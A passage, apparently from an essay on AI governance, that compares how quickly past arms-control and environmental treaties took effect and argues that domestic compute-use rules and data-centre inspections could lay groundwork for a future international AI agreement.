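Even with the failures added, these cases may suggest faster change than is realistic for AI. People remember treaties that came into force, and the fast ones often dealt with easier problems. The Montreal Protocol restricted a small group of chemicals, and manufacturers were already developing substitutes. No one has a substitute for advanced AI, and countries that limit it may give up a great deal of money and military power.

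The objects are different as well. The INF Treaty eliminated fewer than 2,700 missiles, which had no civilian use. AI chips number in the millions, private companies own most of them, and the same chip can serve customers in the morning and train a dangerous model at night. Civilian nuclear power is a closer match, since inspectors there also have to let an industry operate while making sure that nobody diverts its materials. This would make the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 6.5 years a better guide than the INF Treaty's seven months from signing. (In one respect chips may be easier, since inspectors could count new ones at the few factories that make them.)

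With so few cases, adding or removing two could noticeably change the result, so it would be a mistake to read "two of seven" as a 29% chance. The cases are better evidence that fast agreements built on an earlier agreement or on inspectors who were already at work. Planners can put some of this in place before anyone is ready for a full deal. For example, the test-ban treaty's monitoring network detects nuclear explosions around the world even though the treaty isn't in force.

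A government could begin by regulating AI domestically, which requires no treaty. Rodriguez and Cox list a measure that would require companies to use, for example, 80% of their compute to serve customers and at most 20% for research and development. To enforce it, inspectors would have to learn to tell the two uses apart inside a working data centre. If they began in 2027, a president who wanted a deal in 2029 could offer the other side two years of inspection experience.
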